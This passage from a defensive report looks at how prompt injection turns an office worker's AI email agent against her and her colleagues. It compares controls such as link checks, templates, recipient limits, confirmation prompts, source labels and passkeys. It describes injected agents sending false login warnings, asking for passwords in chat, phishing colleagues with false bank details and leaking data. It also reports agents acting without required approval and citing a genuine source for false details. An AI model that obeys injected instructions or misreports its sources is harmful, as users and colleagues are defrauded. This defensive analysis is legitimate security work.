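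For Ruth's request on Monday, the software could give the agent only the weekend's mail. The outsider's message then couldn't include details from the thread about the late invoice. But the agent might also miss that a dull email from Saturday was urgent because of something Ruth had agreed to the month before. And when she asks the agent to chase that invoice, it needs the thread, so the limit protects her least on the tasks where a false message would be most believable.

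### Passwords kept out of the chat

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a customer service agent choose from predefined actions, one of which sends the user to the settings panel to change a password. The developer fixes the destination in advance, and the agent never handles the password. Ruth's firm could do the same for every login by having her sign in through a window that she opens from the application's menu. The model could not write in that window or read what she types there.

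This removes any legitimate reason for the assistant to ask for a password. The agent also has no password to leak, unlike the Computer Use agent described earlier, whose instructions included the user's login details. But it may still have a logged-in session, which lets it do harm without a password.

Even with the separate window, the model can still ask for the password in the chat. The window only lets the firm tell Ruth that a genuine request never comes through the chat, and she has to remember that. A false page could also imitate the window, but signing in with a passkey would protect her because it won't work on the wrong site. The main drawback is that the agent has to stop and wait for Ruth each time a session expires, which defeats the purpose of leaving it to work overnight.

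### The office with the controls in place

Suppose Ruth's firm adopts the link, recipient, template and login controls, and runs a check like Safe Url on every address the agent loads. On Monday the outsider's instructions still steer her agent. It can't write to Owen, because Ruth didn't name him. It can tell her that her access expires today, but the message has no clickable link and marks the claim as coming from an unfamiliar sender.

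The outsider's best remaining option is probably to have the agent ask Ruth for the password in the chat. If she gives it, her mistake might do no harm, because he still has to get the password out of the chat. The agent can't email him, and a web address containing the password would trigger the check. But he might get it if the agent can write somewhere he can read, such as a shared document, so the firm has to count that as a sink too.

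Owen is safer than before, mainly because of the template. But if he still accepts bank details from free-form emails, a steered agent can phish him whenever Ruth lets it write to him in its own words. The firm therefore gets the most protection by restricting messages about payments, where a template causes little inconvenience, and can leave the agent more freedom to arrange meetings.

The table assumes that the injected instruction has already steered the agent.

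| Control | False link to the user | Credential request in chat | Phishing message to a colleague | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Url | May warn her, but not if the page is already public | Doesn't stop the request; can stop the agent from sending the password out in a link | No protection | Asks the user or blocks, for data in web addresses |
| Information-flow control | Helps only if the application marks or withholds untrusted text | Same as for a false link | Can block a message she didn't request; can't guarantee the wording of one she did | Blocks sending to people who may not read the data |
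| Removing untrusted links | Removes the clickable link; the agent can still spell out the address | No protection | Removes links but not false bank details | Closes the route through links; previews need switching off too |
| Only recipients the user names | No protection | No protection | Stops it unless she names the colleague | Stops email to the attacker, but not other routes |
| Fixed templates for outgoing messages | No protection | No protection | Limits the message to the permitted blanks | Limits what a message can carry |
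| Sending limits | No protection | No protection | Reduces the number of people reached | Slows large leaks by email |
| Only the history a task needs | Makes the lure less convincing | Makes the excuse less convincing | Makes the message less convincing | Leaves less to steal |
| Separate login window | No protection if she follows the link | Gives her a reason to refuse; can't stop the request | No protection | Keeps passwords away from the agent, but not its logged-in sessions |

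## What a person can check before acting

Even with those controls in place, a false login warning can reach Ruth and a false account number can reach Owen. Either can stop the attack by checking, but only against information that the steered agent didn't supply. If Ruth asks her assistant whether the warning is genuine, the answer comes from a model that still has the outsider's email in its prompt. She can instead open the purchasing system from her own bookmark and see whether it works normally, since the outsider has no influence on what she sees there.

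### Confirmation prompts

Suppose Ruth's firm has her approve each email before the agent sends it. If the agent writes the approval request, it might accurately describe the email as an update for Owen on the late invoice but leave out the new bank details. Researchers have shown that approval requests can mislead people by omitting what the agent will do.

The platform, meaning the ordinary software around the model, can build the approval request instead. Because the platform carries out the action, it can show Ruth the recipient's actual address, the full text and any attachment. These details are accurate, but they don't tell her whether the action should go ahead. Unless she knows the supplier's real account number, she can't tell that the outsider's number is wrong. The platform could help by showing the number from the firm's supplier records beside it.

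Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one example, the user lets the agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, which turns out to contain full invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

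| What the screen showed | Approved forbidden actions | Approved harmless actions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

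The facts came from a monitor that recorded the agent's actions without relying on the agent's account of them. Hossain and colleagues statistically compared only the two fullest screens. They estimated that the linked statement reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study is therefore better evidence for showing people the facts than for any particular way of arranging them.

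Half the requests in this test were forbidden, a far higher share than Ruth would see. If one request in 1,000 were forbidden and people behaved as they did in the test, the linked statement would raise their chance of stopping it from 45% to 76%, but they would also refuse about 60 more of the 999 harmless requests. In practice, people who almost never see a forbidden request will probably start approving requests without reading them.

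Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most relied on frequent prompts. These can tire people into granting too much, which is one reason to save prompts for serious actions. They also found that Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its email permission was set to "Needs approval". A draft reaches nobody, but a user would reasonably have expected a prompt. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or refuse its actions, including opening Gmail.

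A confirmation prompt protects people less if a model that an injection has steered helps decide whether the prompt appears. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two kinds of confirmation in Google's browser. Software checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent visits one. Before a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause", which suggests that a model has some part in the decision. Parker reports no user tests of these prompts.

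This kind of approval prompt would not help with the false warning in Ruth's summary, because nobody would ask her to approve a line of text.

### Source labels

A label could show Ruth that the warning came from an email sent by someone she has never written to. Software outside the model has to produce this label, because a model steered by an injected prompt can write a false one. In the Copilot demonstration described earlier, the assistant gave false bank details and cited the genuine file as its source.

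Software can record which emails entered the prompt, but it can't easily determine which of them influenced a particular sentence in the agent's output. If the agent summarises 30 emails together, the only safe source label is one that lists all 30. The platform could have the model summarise each email separately, so that every line has one known source, but the model would then miss connections between emails, such as a reply that settles an earlier question.

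Several user tests suggest that linking an AI answer to its sources can help readers catch errors. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked phrases in summaries of medical records to the passages behind them. Readers answered questions faster, and their answers were much more accurate where the summary contained invented material. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) let people in a lab study expand a citation step by step to see the evidence. They corrected AI-written claims better, with about as much effort as when they used a tool for chatting with papers.

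Other tests were less encouraging. *PaperTrail* (2026) matched claims in an answer with evidence from papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less but edited them in much the same way as before. Time pressure and a slow, complicated interface kept them from using the evidence properly. In an eight-person test for *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), participants found long source passages hard to interpret.

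None of these tests included an attacker. They covered whether an answer matches its source, but the warning in Ruth's summary may match the outsider's email perfectly. She could follow the link, find the same claim there and feel reassured. The sender's identity is the part of the label that is useful to her, and it should appear before she clicks anything.

How hard it is to check an agent's output also seems to matter during an attack. In Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents, an interrupting alert raised the share of people who sensed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. The researchers attribute the difference to how hard the output was to verify. Judging from the percentages, only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

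### Asking through a second channel

Owen can check a change of bank details by phoning the supplier. The number has to come from the firm's records, since any number in the message may be the outsider's. Replying to Ruth's email is a weaker check because her agent may read the question and answer it. Messaging her in the office chat has the same problem if the agent can write there too.

If Owen phones Ruth and asks only whether she sent the email about the late invoice, she may honestly say yes, because she asked the agent to write to him and doesn't know that it added an account number. He should read the number out to her, but even this may fail if she checks it by asking her assistant. It is better to call the supplier, who knows its own account number.

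A phone call costs much less than the loss it might prevent. In the earlier example, a mistaken payment cost $50,000 and one request in 1,000 was an attack, for an average loss of $50 per request. If a call costs $5 in staff time, it pays for itself if it stops more than one fraud in ten. The same call would not be worth making for a $40 order of paper, so the firm needs to set an amount above which staff call.

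Ruth could do the equivalent by asking the IT department or opening the purchasing system herself. No user test seems to have measured how often people make such checks when the request comes from their own assistant, or how often the checks expose an attack.

### What a passkey checks for her

Suppose Ruth registers a passkey for her firm's purchasing system. The passkey replaces her password with a pair of cryptographic keys, and the browser checks the site's domain so that she doesn't have to.

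1. Her device creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to the purchasing system. Her device or password manager stores the private key with the system's domain.
2. When she signs in later, the purchasing system sends her browser a challenge, a random value that it uses only once.
3. The browser checks that the page belongs to the domain where she registered the key. If it doesn't, the browser won't let the page use the key.
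4. Ruth unlocks the key with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Her device signs the challenge together with information identifying the site.
5. The purchasing system uses the public key to verify the signature, and checks that the challenge and the site are the right ones.

If Ruth's assistant sends her to the outsider's copy of the login page, his page can fetch a real challenge from the purchasing system and pass it on, but the browser won't use her key because the page is on his domain. He gets no password to reuse and no signature that the real system would accept, however much Ruth trusts the assistant and however closely the page resembles the real one.

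But this protects only the act of signing in. A phisher can still go after other things:

- *Card numbers.* Ruth can type one into a false checkout page, like the one Radware's researchers had assistants build.
- *Payments.* Owen can sign in to the real bank with a passkey and then approve a transfer to the wrong account.
- *Personal facts.* Her home address, or the name of a colleague who approves large orders, needs no login to steal.
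- *Consent on a genuine site.* The passkey works normally there, and Ruth may then grant an attacker's application access to her mail.
- *Sessions that are already open.* A steered agent can act in any account where it is signed in.
- *Other ways in.* If the purchasing system still accepts a password or a recovery code, the false page can ask for that instead.

The firm can close the last of these by removing passwords and making account recovery stricter, though employees who lose their devices will then need more help. The others require different controls. For payments, the bank could show Owen the account holder's name before he confirms, giving him another fact the agent didn't write.

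### What phishing training achieves

Many firms train their staff to recognise phishing, often by sending them simulated attacks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an eight-month randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health. Each of the 19,789 employees in the trial received one simulated phishing email a month, and ten different emails were used in all.

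The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw an error page. In the other four, they saw a training page that was either static or interactive, and either general or based on the email they had just fallen for.

Training reduced the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With the ten emails weighted equally, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. The choice of email mattered much more. An email about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

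The effect was small partly because only people who clicked received any training, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed the interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email. They may have been more careful to begin with, so this doesn't show that everyone would improve if the firm made them finish it.

The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently someone had taken it and whether they clicked. This is weaker evidence than the randomised trial, and it can't rule out a benefit that doesn't fade over the year.

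Other trials had similar results. According to Ho and colleagues, a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues found no benefit from such phishing training and some sign of harm. A smaller study by the same group found a small improvement, but emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well. This suggests that most of the benefit may come from being reminded of the threat. Firms that look only at their own click rates can easily miss this, because a fall may just mean that the latest email was less tempting. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) adds that click rates also don't separate people who are always likely to click from people whose behaviour has changed.

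None of these trials tested a message from the recipient's own assistant. Staff learn to look for an unfamiliar sender, a strange address or an odd tone, and a message from Ruth's assistant would have none of these. If training makes Ruth warier only of outsiders, it lowers *o*, the chance that she complies with an outsider's email, but leaves *a*, the chance that she complies with the assistant, unchanged. Using the trial's click rates, and assuming as before that half of people would click a link from their assistant, injection would then need to steer the agent 24% of the time, instead of 28%, to beat ordinary phishing.

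Advice about the request should carry over to phishing through an agent better than advice about the sender. People can follow rules like "never type a password into the chat" and "phone the supplier before changing an account number" whoever seems to be asking, and without suspecting anything. Li and colleagues also propose letting people experience simulated attacks by their own agents. Over 90% of the participants who noticed an attack after seeing one of the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. That figure excludes participants who missed the attack, and the researchers didn't follow up to see whether anyone became more cautious.
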